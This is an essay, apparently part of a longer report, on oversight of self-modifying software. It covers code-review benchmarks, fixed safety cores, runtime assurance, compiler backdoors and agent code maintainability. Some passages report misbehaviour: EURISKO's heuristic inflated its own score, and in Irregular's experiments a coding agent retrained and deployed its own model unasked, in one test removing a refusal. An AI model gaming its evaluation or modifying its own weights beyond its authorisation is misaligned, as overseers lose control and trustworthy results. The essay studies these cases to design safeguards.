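The best results so far come from a benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1,000 changes, drawn from 98 open-source projects, that each introduced a bug people later confirmed and fixed. Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, taking about ten minutes and costing about $3 per change. Opus 4.6, which is about five months older, did so in 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was accepted, but only 64.2% of those that people discovered afterwards.

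In November, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reported that even the best reviewers tested found only about a third of known defects. The gap is probably mainly due to the use of older models. One of the best reviewers used GPT-5-mini and found 33.7%. Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini, and it found 33.4% of the bugs that people had discovered after acceptance, which are the bugs most like the defects in *CR-Bench-v2*.

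Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms. Pereira and colleagues measured them indirectly, by having language models judge whether each comment was useful. Google's Gemini Code Assist did well on this measure, with 78.0% of its comments judged useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged it by the quality of its comments would badly overestimate how many defects it catches. The usefulness scores are uncertain because the three judging models' scores differed consistently, and human experts often disagreed with one another.

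Reviewers do worse under conditions that are common in a self-modifying system. Yang and colleagues found that reviewers missed more bugs in large changes, in changes meant to fix other bugs, and where the fault was not visible in the changed lines. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Some reviewers also relied on misleading comments in the code. In the library's program, a reviewer that read only the lines altered by the third change would have had little chance of noticing the fault with renewed books.

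People and models also differed in what they caught, with people better at spotting maintainability problems and models better at spotting severe bugs. Yang and colleagues calculate that together they would catch 82.1% of the bugs in the benchmark, but that figure depends on how they built the benchmark. Human reviewers had already caught about half of those bugs, and the model catches 64.2% of the rest. The benchmark also contains only bugs that somebody eventually found. Still, the results support using a model as an additional reviewer, as Pereira and colleagues recommend. They advise against letting it decide alone which changes to accept.

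### Which diagnoses a system can check

A system that reports a fault can often supply evidence that anyone can test. When Claude diagnosed the crashing training jobs, an engineer could check the diagnosis by turning the debugging flag on and off and seeing whether the jobs crashed. That test works however Claude found the flag, and whether or not anyone trusts Claude. A report that no faults remain comes with no such evidence unless the system also supplies a proof.

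The same difference runs through the other claims that a self-modifying system might make:

| Claim | Is the question precise? | Is checking easier than finding the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| This input crashes the program | Yes | Yes, by running the program on it |
| This change introduced the fault | Yes, if the fault can be reproduced | Yes, by testing the versions just before and after the change |
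| The repair works for this input | Yes, if the right output is known | Yes, by running the repaired program |
| The repair breaks nothing else | Only with a full specification | Only if the system supplies a proof |
| This is the safest method | No | No |

"Find the safest method" is not precise because it leaves open which harms count and how to weigh them.

Even if the librarian settled both, checking the answer would be about as hard as finding it. A checker can verify a matrix product using only the two matrices and the product, but to verify that a method is the safest, it would have to rule out every safer method, including those nobody has thought of. The library's modifier never proposed trying the catalogue again at two o'clock, so a checker that compared only the modifier's proposals would have missed that option too. There is also no equivalent of Freivalds' random column that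 would expose any unsafe method with a known probability. The chance that a test reveals a danger depends on how often the test cases include it.

People can make a narrower request instead. The librarian could list three methods, including the retry, and ask which would have sent the fewest wrong notices on last year's catalogue records. The system could run all three and count the wrong notices, and a separate program could check the count. But she would first have to define a wrong notice. If her definition left out loans renewed on their last day, the system could answer her question correctly and still choose a method that sends those borrowers the wrong email.

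## The view that some part must stay beyond the software's reach

The librarian may never define every wrong notice, but she can decide what the reminder program must never be able to do. For example, she could remove its ability to send email and give that job to a separate twenty-line program. The reminder program would hand over its drafts, and the small program would send at most 300 a night and stop when she pressed a button. Even if the modifier rewrote the reminder program every night for years, she would still understand the part that decides what borrowers receive.

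People who hold the fifth view want a fixed core like this in any software that modifies itself. They argue that people don't have to understand everything that changes, as long as they understand the core and it can overrule the rest. Another example of such a core is a proof checker that the modifier cannot edit. The core must also be impossible to bypass. If the modifier can give the reminder program its own connection to the mail server, the program can get around the limit of 300.

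### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, who built a program called EURISKO at Stanford around 1980, was one of the first people to need a fixed core. EURISKO used rules of thumb, called heuristics, to look for new concepts in fields such as mathematics, and it could write new heuristics and change old ones. Each heuristic had a score for its worth, which rose when it helped make a valuable discovery.

Lenat recounted that one of the first heuristics EURISKO wrote soon had almost the highest possible score. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable, though nobody could see this at first. Lenat had trouble preventing this kind of trick because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he put there. He eventually moved a small amount of code to a protected level that the rest of the program could not modify.

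EURISKO wrote another heuristic, which was to delete all machine-written heuristics because they were bad. This happened to be one of the first that EURISKO deleted. These are one author's anecdotes about one program, but they show that a self-modifying program can undermine its own scoring without anyone planning it, and that adding more editable safeguards may not help.

### Simplex

Control engineers reached a similar conclusion while looking for a safe way to upgrade control software in a running plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents Simplex, an architecture with two controllers. One is complex and unverified but performs better than the other, which is simple, verified and trusted. A switch, also simple and verified, selects which controller is in charge. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex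 as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

The same idea works for sorting a list. An unverified program runs first, with a time limit. The system then checks that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the program runs out of time or its output fails the check, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, however the unverified program works, and engineers can calculate the longest time the sort will take.

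Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarises the argument that Lui Sha published under that title in 2001. Sha was answering people who hoped to make software reliable by writing several different versions of it. He replied that the number of versions matters less than whether one of them is a simple, reliable core. He used a standard formula for the chance that a program runs for a time t without failing:

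R(t) = e^(−λt)

Here λ is the failure rate. Sha assumed that it rises in proportion to the program's complexity and falls in proportion to the development effort.

Suppose a team puts all its effort into one complex program and λt is 0.1 for its mission. The program then has a 90.5% chance of finishing without a failure. If the team instead splits its effort among three versions that vote, each version fails three times as often and has a 74.1% chance of finishing. The chance that at least two of the three finish is only 83.3%, even if their failures are independent.

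Now suppose the team spends half its effort on a core that is a tenth as complex. The core's λt is 0.1 × 1/10 × 2 = 0.02, which gives it a 98.0% chance of finishing. The complex program gets the other half of the effort, so it fails more often than before, but the core can take over when that happens. The numbers are invented, and real failure rates do not follow such a simple rule, but the calculation shows why a team with a limited budget might do better to build a small core well.

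Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a backup based on the simpler control laws of the older 747. Aviation engineers call this kind of arrangement runtime assurance and use it for controllers that nobody can fully verify in advance, including adaptive ones that change in flight. On some F-16 fighters, a system of this type also monitors the human pilot. It continually calculates the path of an automatic pull-up and takes control if the aircraft is about to pass the last point from which the pull-up would clear the ground.

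### When the switch must act

The switch has to act before the danger arrives, because the simple controller cannot recover from every situation. Engineers therefore work out the set of states from which it can. Let x be the state of the machine, such as its position and speed. They look for a function V(x) and a threshold c, and define the recoverable set as all the states for which:

V(x) ≤ c

They then have to prove that every state in this set is safe and that V never rises above c while the simple controller is operating the system.

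Take a drone that must stay below 120 metres. It is at height h and climbing at v metres per second. The simple controller does only one thing, which is to slow the climb by 2 metres per second every second until it stops. From the moment it takes over, the drone rises another v²/4 metres. So a suitable function is:

V(x) = h + v²/4, with c = 120

V is the greatest height the drone will reach if the simple controller takes over now. When the drone is at 90 metres and climbing at 8 metres per second, V is 90 + 16 = 106 metres. After one second of slowing down, the drone is at 97 metres and climbing at 6 metres per second, and V is still 106.

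At 100 metres and 10 metres per second, V is 125. The drone is 20 metres below its limit, but the simple controller can no longer keep it from exceeding that limit. Switching to the simple controller only when the drone is close to 120 metres would therefore be too late.

The switch also has to allow for what could happen before it next checks. Suppose that it checks once a second and that the complex controller can speed up the climb by as much as 2 metres per second every second. From 90 metres and 8 metres per second, the worst the complex controller can do in the next second is to reach 99 metres and 10 metres per second, where V is 124. The switch must therefore hand over now, although V is only 106. If it checks ten times a second, the worst case at the next check is about 107.6, and the complex controller can keep flying. In general, if x′ stands for any state the machine could reach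 before the next check, the switch hands over when:

max V(x′) > c

This calculation uses the strength of the drone's motors but nothing about the complex controller's code, so it remains valid even if a modifier rewrites that controller three hundred times. This makes runtime assurance attractive for self-modifying software.

This approach suits physical machines because the laws of motion stay the same when the software changes, sensors can measure height and speed, and the limit is a number. A simple, safe action is also usually available, such as stopping the climb. Engineers must still leave a margin for gusts of wind and faulty readings. For a more complicated aircraft, they also need a more complicated V, often one that behaves like energy and decreases while the simple controller is active. If their model of the aircraft is wrong, the proof does not apply to the real aircraft.

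### Harm without a measurable boundary

It is much harder to find a V for the library, because no quantity rises steadily as the reminder program gets closer to sending a wrong notice. A controller also can't recall the email once it has been sent.

The librarian's small mail program could still catch the fault with renewed books if it had a rule to look up each book just before sending and hold the email unless the catalogue lists the book as overdue. This is easier than proving that the reminder program never writes a wrong notice, because the mail program only has to be right about the email it is about to send. However, the librarian has to think of the rule, just as she would have to think of the specification for a proof. The mail program also has no good fallback if the catalogue does not respond. Holding the email may be acceptable for a library, but not for a hospital that reminds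 patients to take their medicine.

A fixed core works best on things it can count, such as emails, payments, deleted files or hours of computing time. It can do little about harm done through permitted actions. For example, the librarian's limit would allow three hundred misleading emails.

Some designers also put the acceptance of new versions in the core. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an architecture with a frozen base model. The system may change only the agent code around the model and a small add-on that steers the model. Each change must pass a statistical gate that issues a certificate for auditors, and the gate has a fixed error budget for the whole run.

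A budget of this kind matters because small risks add up over a lineage. If a gate has a 1% chance of letting each harmful change through, and 300 harmful changes come up, the chance that at least one gets through is about 95%. One simple remedy is to allow a 0.5% chance of error on the first change and 0.25% on the second, halving it each time so that the total never exceeds 1%. But each change then needs stronger evidence than the last, and soon almost no change has enough to pass. The guarantee also covers only the kind of harm that the gate measures.

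### The tools that build the software

The core also has to include the tools that turn source code into a running program. An untrusted compiler can add instructions that appear in no source file, so reading the source code is not enough to certify the program.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made this problem famous in 1984. He made two alterations to a compiler. The first added a secret way into the login program whenever the compiler compiled it. The second put both alterations into the new compiler whenever the old one compiled a clean copy of its own source code. Thompson could then delete every trace of the alterations from the source, and they would still pass from each version of the compiler to the next.

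The remedy is a procedure called diverse double-compiling. Henry Spencer proposed it in a short post in 1998, and Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked it out, proved it correct under stated assumptions and tried it. It answers one question: does a compiler's executable, the file that the machine runs, match the source code that people can read? Call the executable A and its supposed source s_A. An earlier compiler, the parent, is supposed to have produced A, and its source is s_P. The tester also needs a second compiler, T, from somewhere else. The procedure has four steps:

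1. Rebuild A in the way its makers say they built it. If the result differs from A, some input is not under control, and the tester has to find it first. A corrupted compiler can pass this step, so passing proves little.
2. Compile the parent's source, s_P, with T. The result is called stage 1.
3. Compile s_A with stage 1. The result is called stage 2.
4. Compare stage 2 with A, bit by bit.

If c(s, X) means the result of compiling source s with compiler X, the test is whether:

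c(s_A, c(s_P, T)) = A

Stage 2 and A can be identical even though different compilers almost never produce the same machine instructions. Stage 1 will look different from the original parent, but both come from the same source, so they should behave the same way, including when they translate s_A. Similarly, two compilers will turn a program that adds 2 and 2 into different instructions, but both versions will print 4. If A contains Thompson's alterations and T does not, stage 2 will lack them and the comparison will fail.

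According to Wheeler, the test assumes that T, the computers that run the test, the tool that compares the files and the means of obtaining them are all trustworthy. T must handle every language feature that s_P uses, and the compiler that s_P describes must be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input. T may be slow or lack features that s_P does not use, and it may even contain malicious code that does not affect the test. A tester who doubts T can repeat the procedure with another compiler, and an attacker would then have to corrupt both.

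John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in the 1980s that independently written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, so independent compilers might also share faults. Wheeler replies that a hidden, self-copying alteration takes clever programming and is extremely unlikely to appear in two compilers by accident. He applied the procedure to four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, and a Lisp compiler he knew to be corrupt.

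A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source code. Someone still has to check the source for malicious code. Since s_P and s_A are often almost the same, that usually means reading one of them and a list of differences.

*The Coding Agent Bootstrap* applies Thompson's question to coding agents that can regenerate themselves from a specification. People could trust the specification, the model's weights, the first agent or the environment it runs in. Diverse double-compiling does not carry over directly, because it needs a deterministic compiler and a language that defines what the compiled program must do. Two models given the same English specification will write different programs, which will probably behave differently too. People can read those programs but cannot read a model's weights in the same way, so it matters a great deal who can change the weights.

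### When the model is within reach

In *Hyperagents*, the system could not edit the model's weights. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weights model, and many companies now run such models on their own computers, where the weights are ordinary files.

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes what can follow. In its experiments, the same model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain English into a query language that the researchers had invented, and at first it got none of the test queries right.

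The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. They did not mention training or replacing the model. The agent had access to the application's code, the tests, the weights, the training tools and the means to deploy a new model. It identified the model as the source of the problem, trained it further and deployed the new version. From then on, the new model ran the application and every new instance of the agent.

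Agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application could clearly be fixed in ordinary code. Capable models proposed training even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole replacement.

The change could also affect behavior well beyond the fault. Irregular showed that a model updated in this way could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source. In another test, the update removed a refusal the model had learned. Both effects spread to everything that used the model.

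The researchers chose a language that the model could not know and gave the agent every permission it needed, so the experiments show that such a replacement can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary companies. The request was realistic, though, because people usually ask for repairs by saying "Make it work", which leaves the method open.

Irregular recommends controlling both whether an agent may modify the model at all and how people evaluate and approve the resulting model before it goes into service. Both controls are needed because training a model and deploying one can each be legitimate, while the combination may produce a lasting change that nobody authorised. Approval requires more than a quick look at the application, since the effects of training are hard to determine in full. In the library example, the modifier may prepare a new mail program, but only the librarian can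 install it.

Models may soon need fewer tools to change their own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) described experiments in which a model edited its own weights and repaired a damaged copy of itself. If that ability spreads, withholding training tools will provide less protection, and restricting write access to the weights file will matter more.

### Does a fixed core limit improvement?

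People who build self-improving systems object that every fixed part limits how much the system can improve, an argument Zhang and colleagues make in *Hyperagents*. A program improved by a fixed program can only get as good as the fixed program's design allows. Adding a third program to improve the fixed one does not help, because the third is then fixed, and the same problem recurs with each program added. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system without such a limit must be able to modify every part of itself, in principle including the evaluator and the rule for choosing parents.

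Their experiments offer some support. Improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scores may be the reason. This is plausible because a system that already does well on a test learns little more from it. But they did not compare these results with runs in which the evaluator changes, which would settle the question.

The objection is weaker as an argument against having any core. Zhang and colleagues accept that every working system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware or its objective, so the dispute is about where to put that boundary. They kept parts such as the evaluator beyond the system's reach for safety, to prevent the system from gaming its evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable. They would like later systems to be able to modify more of these fixed parts, eventually including the hardware.

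Letting a system modify a part doesn't guarantee that the part improves. When Zhang and colleagues let their system rewrite the rule for choosing parents, it did not beat the rule that people had written. In every run, it soon rediscovered a well-known formula for balancing promising candidates against untried ones. It then added bonuses and adjustments, and the researchers think this extra complexity may have held it back.

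People can still change a core that is beyond the software's reach. In the sorting example, engineers may replace the slow verified program with a faster one that they have also verified, which raises the guaranteed minimum performance. When a run levels off, people can study it, write harder tests and start again. Improvement then continues, but only as fast as people can revise the core, and a company may feel that it cannot wait if its competitors let their systems revise their own tests.

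How much a core limits the software's improvement depends on what is in it. The librarian's button and her limit of 300 emails do not stop the reminder program from getting better at its job. A fixed evaluator is more restrictive, because the modifier can only optimize for what the evaluator measures. Fixing the evaluator also preserves its mistakes. In the library, the modifier never changed the counts of missed reminders, complaints and late emails, but it still produced a program that emailed borrowers who had renewed on time.

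## Does repeated modification make code harder to maintain?

A fixed core limits what the rest of the software can do, but it does not keep that software readable. Someone still has to repair the reminder program when it fails, and repairs may get harder with every generation. Lehman's law of increasing complexity predicts that they will unless someone works to limit complexity, but the evidence from human projects is mixed.

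Experiments with programs that change themselves offer more direct evidence, but those that ran for thousands of generations used small puzzles and no language models. The experiments with language models and realistic code lasted only one to eight changes.

### Useless code in evolved programs

Genetic programming is a form of evolutionary search that changes programs at random. It often stores each program as a tree of instructions. An operation called crossover makes a new program by replacing a random branch of one tree with a random branch from another.

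Programs bred this way tend to grow without getting better, which researchers call bloat. Much of the added code has no effect. For example, "x and not x" is always false, so "x and not x and y" is false whatever y is, even if y is a branch of ten thousand instructions.

In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) bred programs for a six-input logic puzzle and tested them on all 64 possible cases. In a typical run, a program from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which 111 affected its output. A program from generation 500 had 16,831 instructions, of which 141 affected its output. By then every program in the population had achieved a perfect score at least once, so the growth was not improving results.

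One explanation is that useless code protects useful code. Crossover often breaks a program when it cuts into useful instructions. If 100 of a program's 200 instructions are useful, a random cut hits one of them half the time, but if 100 of 10,000 are useful, it does so only 1% of the time. The longer program is no better at the puzzle, but its offspring are more likely to work.

The lecture slides *GP & Bloat* list other explanations for bloat. Useless code may get copied because it sits next to useful code. Crossover can insert a branch of any size but can remove only a limited amount of code without doing damage. Finally, many more long programs than short ones do the same job.

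*The Struggle for Existence* (2023) supports the idea that unused code can protect a program from harmful mutations. In its simulation, long programs full of code that never ran took over when each program could mutate only once. They had no advantage when every instruction could mutate, because extra length then gave no protection. Useless code that did run used up scarce computing time, and programs containing it died out.

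Bloat may also have a limit. Once programs are so large that crossover almost never damages one, selection stops favouring size, and programs shrink about as often as they grow. Langdon suggested that this happens when program size is near the population size multiplied by the number of useful instructions per program. For 500 programs with about 497 useful instructions each, that is roughly 250,000 instructions. In longer runs, with 50 programs and up to 100,000 generations, the largest program exceeded 100 million instructions, but by the end of each run the average size had fallen to 6% or less of that run's maximum.

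Bloated programs can still improve. *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2026) reports that hundreds of improvements typically came late in runs of 100,000 generations. *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2022) also reports continued progress over as many as a million generations, but says that very deep programs are harder to improve because the effect of a change far down the program tree tends to disappear before it reaches the output.

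A language model does not cut code at random, so protection against random cuts is a poor explanation for what it writes. The more useful lesson is that code grows when nothing discourages growth, as Xu found before adding a limit on new lines. Bloat is a fairly mild problem for an auditor if a tool can find and hide the useless code. Such a tool would not help with the library's reminder program, because both odd lines have an effect.

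### An evolved circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the best-known artefact of this more difficult kind, a circuit evolved on a chip whose connections software can rearrange. Thompson tested every candidate on the real chip and bred from those that came closest to telling a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. After about 3,500 generations, a circuit of at most 100 cells did this well. It had no clock, which designers would normally use to time the signals.

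Some parts of Thompson's circuit looked unnecessary but were needed, as Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) recounts. Thompson could hold many cells at a constant value without affecting the result. But performance suffered when he did this to a few others, even though they had no connection leading to the working part of the circuit. They presumably acted through some physical property of the chip that the wiring diagram does not show, and Thompson could not fully explain how.

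An auditor tracing the connections would have crossed those cells out. Most software does not depend on the physics of one chip, but it may well depend on timing or on another system's undocumented behavior. The 26-hour wait, for example, depends on when the catalogue produces its next list.

Unexpected code is also harder to read. In *The Impact of Code Bloat on Genetic Program Comprehension*, Kosar, Kovačević and colleagues report that people in an earlier experiment understood automatically generated grammars (the formal rules that define a language) less well than manually written ones, mainly because the generated solutions were unexpected.

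### SlopCodeBench

Language models learn from human code and write more conventional programs. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when they repeatedly extend their own code. It has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, an agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, a new session starts with a new specification and the existing code, but no record of the earlier conversation.

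One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. The tool must then handle JavaScript and C++, search by code structure, make automatic fixes and finally support three more languages. The specification covers only what the program must do, so an agent that builds assumptions about Python into every function will have to work around them or remove them at the next checkpoint.

Orlanski and colleagues used two measures of quality. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. It relies on cyclomatic complexity, CC, which counts the independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a CC of 1, and each simple "if" adds 1. Every function f has a mass:

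mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

Suppose that the library's program has grown to three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the list | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Choose the borrowers | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| Send the emails | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |

Only the middle function has a CC above 10, so erosion is 72 / 118 = 0.61. The next change needs 13 more lines with three branches. If the modifier adds them to the middle function, its CC becomes 15, its length 49 lines and its mass 105, and erosion rises to 105 / 151 = 0.70. If the modifier instead puts them in a separate 16-line function and adds one line to call it, erosion falls to about 0.54. The measure can jump in a program this small, because erosion would be zero if the middle function's CC were 10.

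The other measure is verbosity:

Verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines)

The wasteful patterns come from a list of 137 rules. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once, so a 200-line program with 30 wasteful lines and 20 duplicated lines, with 10 lines in both groups, has a verbosity of 40 / 200 = 0.20.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts at a problem and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It first used a standard library to read the user's options, but by the last checkpoint it used a hand-written loop with a near-identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

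No agent completed a whole problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test, including those carried over from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of the checkpoints. When every model received the same basic prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 67.3% on the tests of each checkpoint's main features alone.

Newer models may do better, but the evidence is limited. Tabbit's *SlopCodeBench* (2026) lists a community test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable each passed 10 of 30 checkpoints. The test used only six problems, with one run per model, and Tabbit could not recheck the original source. GPT 5.5 ranks first on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard.

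### Comparison with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 changes from each project's history. In the table below, a step is one checkpoint for the agents and one sampled change for the human projects.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
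| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

Human code usually becomes more verbose too, but much more slowly. The comparison is not quite fair, because the agents' programs were new and most of the human projects were established. A new program may erode quickly no matter who writes it. A fairer test would have people write the same 36 programs under the same rules.

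Erosion cannot exceed 1, so the agents' rate cannot continue for long either. A program at 0.68 that gained 0.0264 at each checkpoint would reach 1 after about twelve more checkpoints. Eight checkpoints are too few to show where the rise levels off.

A prompt telling agents to avoid heavy nesting, oversized functions and needless checks made their code much better at the start. It lowered GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, which is below the human average, and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. High erosion is therefore not inevitable for these models. But quality still generally declined from one checkpoint to the next, at about the same rate as without the prompt. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved from start to end under this prompt.

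Cleaner code did not bring better results. GPT 5.5 passed 9.2% of checkpoints with the same prompt, compared with 14.8% without it. Erosion also barely correlated with whether an agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.018, on a scale from −1 to 1). Program length correlated somewhat more strongly (−0.212), and longer programs cost noticeably more to extend.

Agents passed fewer tests at later checkpoints, but those checkpoints may have been harder, so the decline does not show that the agents' code had become harder to extend. Separating the two effects requires giving the same agent the same task twice, starting from different code each time.

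### The same task on different code

Pan, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026), using 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third changes twice, once on code written by the project's developers and once on the code left by its own earlier attempts. The task, model and tests were the same both times.

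Across 1,996 such pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code than on the developers' code. All ten combinations of five coding systems and two models did worse on the agents' code. The gap grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. When a solution also had to pass the tests of every earlier change, the success rate was 33.6% on the developers' code and 19.6% on the agents' own.

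Agents did worse on their own code mostly because it was already broken. In 68% of the pairs, it failed some earlier test before the new task began. On that code, agents solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often than on the developers' code, and only 1.9% of their attempts ended with every test passing. When their own code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents then succeeded 56.6% of the time on their own code and 54.3% on the developers', a difference that chance could explain.

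In one of the failures, an agent repeated its own earlier mistake. It had to add a function that reads a list of changes from text, but its code dropped the line-ending characters when it split the text into lines. The code failed hidden tests that the agent never saw. At the next change, the agent found its faulty code, copied the approach and failed again. When it started from the developers' code instead, the same agent solved that second task.

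A self-modifying system could avoid much of this by accepting only versions that pass every earlier test. Neither Xu's system nor the Darwin Gödel Machine requires new versions to do so.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) had reported a less comforting result in June. Its method, CodeThread, removes the contents of certain functions from a real project and has an agent rewrite them. If the agent's version passes the project's existing tests, an agent attempts a real follow-up task on it. An agent also attempts that task on the original human code.

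Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of four models and four sets of tasks, by up to 13.1 points. Some of the differences are tiny. On one set, a gap of 3.1 points is a single task out of 32. But across all the tasks that the four models had in common, the average loss was about 5.5 points, mostly due to one set of 259 tasks from professional projects. GPT-5 showed no overall loss.

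Patel and colleagues then looked at the cases in which an agent succeeded on only one of the two versions. Changes in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors predicted which version the agent would succeed on, but the length and complexity of the first agent's code did not. For example, an agent might write a function that returns nothing where the human version reports an error. When the agent's code differed in this way, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. This accounts for only part of the loss, since they could not isolate the causes of about three quarters of the failures they examined.

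### Why the two results differ

The agents' code in CodeThread had passed the existing tests, and Pan and colleagues found no disadvantage for code that met this condition. Part of the difference may come from the models, since CodeThread used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others from around that time, while Pan and colleagues used newer ones. The tasks also differed. The follow-up task in CodeThread always concerned the functions that the agent had just rewritten, whereas 55 of the 200 later tasks in Pan and colleagues' experiment had nothing to do with the earlier changes. Pan and colleagues also cannot rule out a small loss. For code that passed the earlier tests, their estimate for solving the new task alone ranges from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 1.1.

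I think the more important reason is that two programs can pass the same tests and still behave differently. A function that returns nothing instead of reporting an error may pass every test until a later task depends on the error. Pan and colleagues describe a similar case. An agent made a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python by correcting only the places its task used, while the developers had made a single correction that covered the whole file. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next, but the third task brought in other code from the project that relied on the developers' correction, and the agent's version crashed.

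Both experiments are also somewhat biased towards the human code. The follow-up tests come from the project's real history, so they fit the choices its developers made. An agent's function that reports a different kind of error may be just as good and still fail those tests. The models may also have seen the developers' code in training.

The studies agree that visible features of the code explain little about later failures. Erosion hardly predicted the next result in SlopCodeBench, and complexity measures did not explain the losses in CodeThread. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including size and complexity, and found none linked to failure at the next task. Over a short series of changes by agents, hidden differences in behaviour therefore seem to matter more than untidy code.

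Pan and colleagues found that when both attempts at a task succeeded, agents used only about 3% more tokens on their own code. The difference may not stay this small over a long lineage. Edwards-Alexander's 17,000-line file became far easier to change after restructuring, and a file like that might build up over three hundred small changes, though it cannot after only two or three.

### Code that people have to maintain

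None of these experiments had a person make the next change. An agent can quickly read fourteen nearly identical branches, but a person who wants to change how a program reads its options has to check whether all fourteen are the same, and may miss the one that differs. Code could therefore remain easy for agents to extend while becoming unpleasant for people to work on.

Reviewers object to some of agents' code even when it passes its tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by agents, most of which had passed the automated tests. The maintainers were not told who or what had written the changes. Their judgments are subjective, and they accepted only 68% of a set of human changes that the projects had already merged.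 Even after adjusting for this, about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

Some rejections concerned style or a project's own standards. In others, the change did not solve the problem or broke other code, so poor maintainability is only part of the explanation. The models were no newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had one attempt with no feedback. METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the problems.

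*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with 151 participants, almost all of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. A different group then extended that code without AI help. Extending code written with an assistant did not differ significantly from extending code written without one.

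This is the most direct evidence about human maintainers, and it counts against the idea that AI code is inherently hard to work with. But developers in the first group could reject or rewrite the assistant's code, and a self-modifying system has nobody to do that. These developers also made only one change before handing the code over.

Anthropic defines good code partly as code that another engineer can understand and build on. It reports that many of its staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and is "roughly at parity today". The company expects Claude's code to be better within the year. This is opinion rather than measurement, and the company sells Claude, but the staff who hold this opinion work with the code every day and compare it with the work of very good engineers.

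The judgement of Anthropic's staff can be right even if the other results are too. Anthropic's engineers direct and review what Claude writes, while the agents in SlopCodeBench worked alone, most of them with a prompt that asked only for a correct program. The staff were also judging newer models than most of those in these studies. Poor code may remain where review is weaker. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) reports that quality problems introduced by AI assistants often persist in projects that are in use.

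The studies also cover very different numbers of changes:

| Study | Changes in a row | Who or what continues the work |
|---|---|---|
| Langdon (2017) | Up to 100,000 generations | Random crossover |
| Thompson | About 3,500 generations | An evolutionary algorithm |
| Orlanski and colleagues | 3 to 8 | An agent in a fresh session |
| Pan and colleagues | 3 | An agent in a fresh session |
| Patel and colleagues | 2 | An agent |
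| Borg and colleagues | 2 | Programmers without AI |
| METR | 1 | Nobody, since maintainers only reviewed the change |

None of the studies here had people maintain a program that a language model had modified hundreds of times, which is the case relevant to the library.

### An experiment that could settle it

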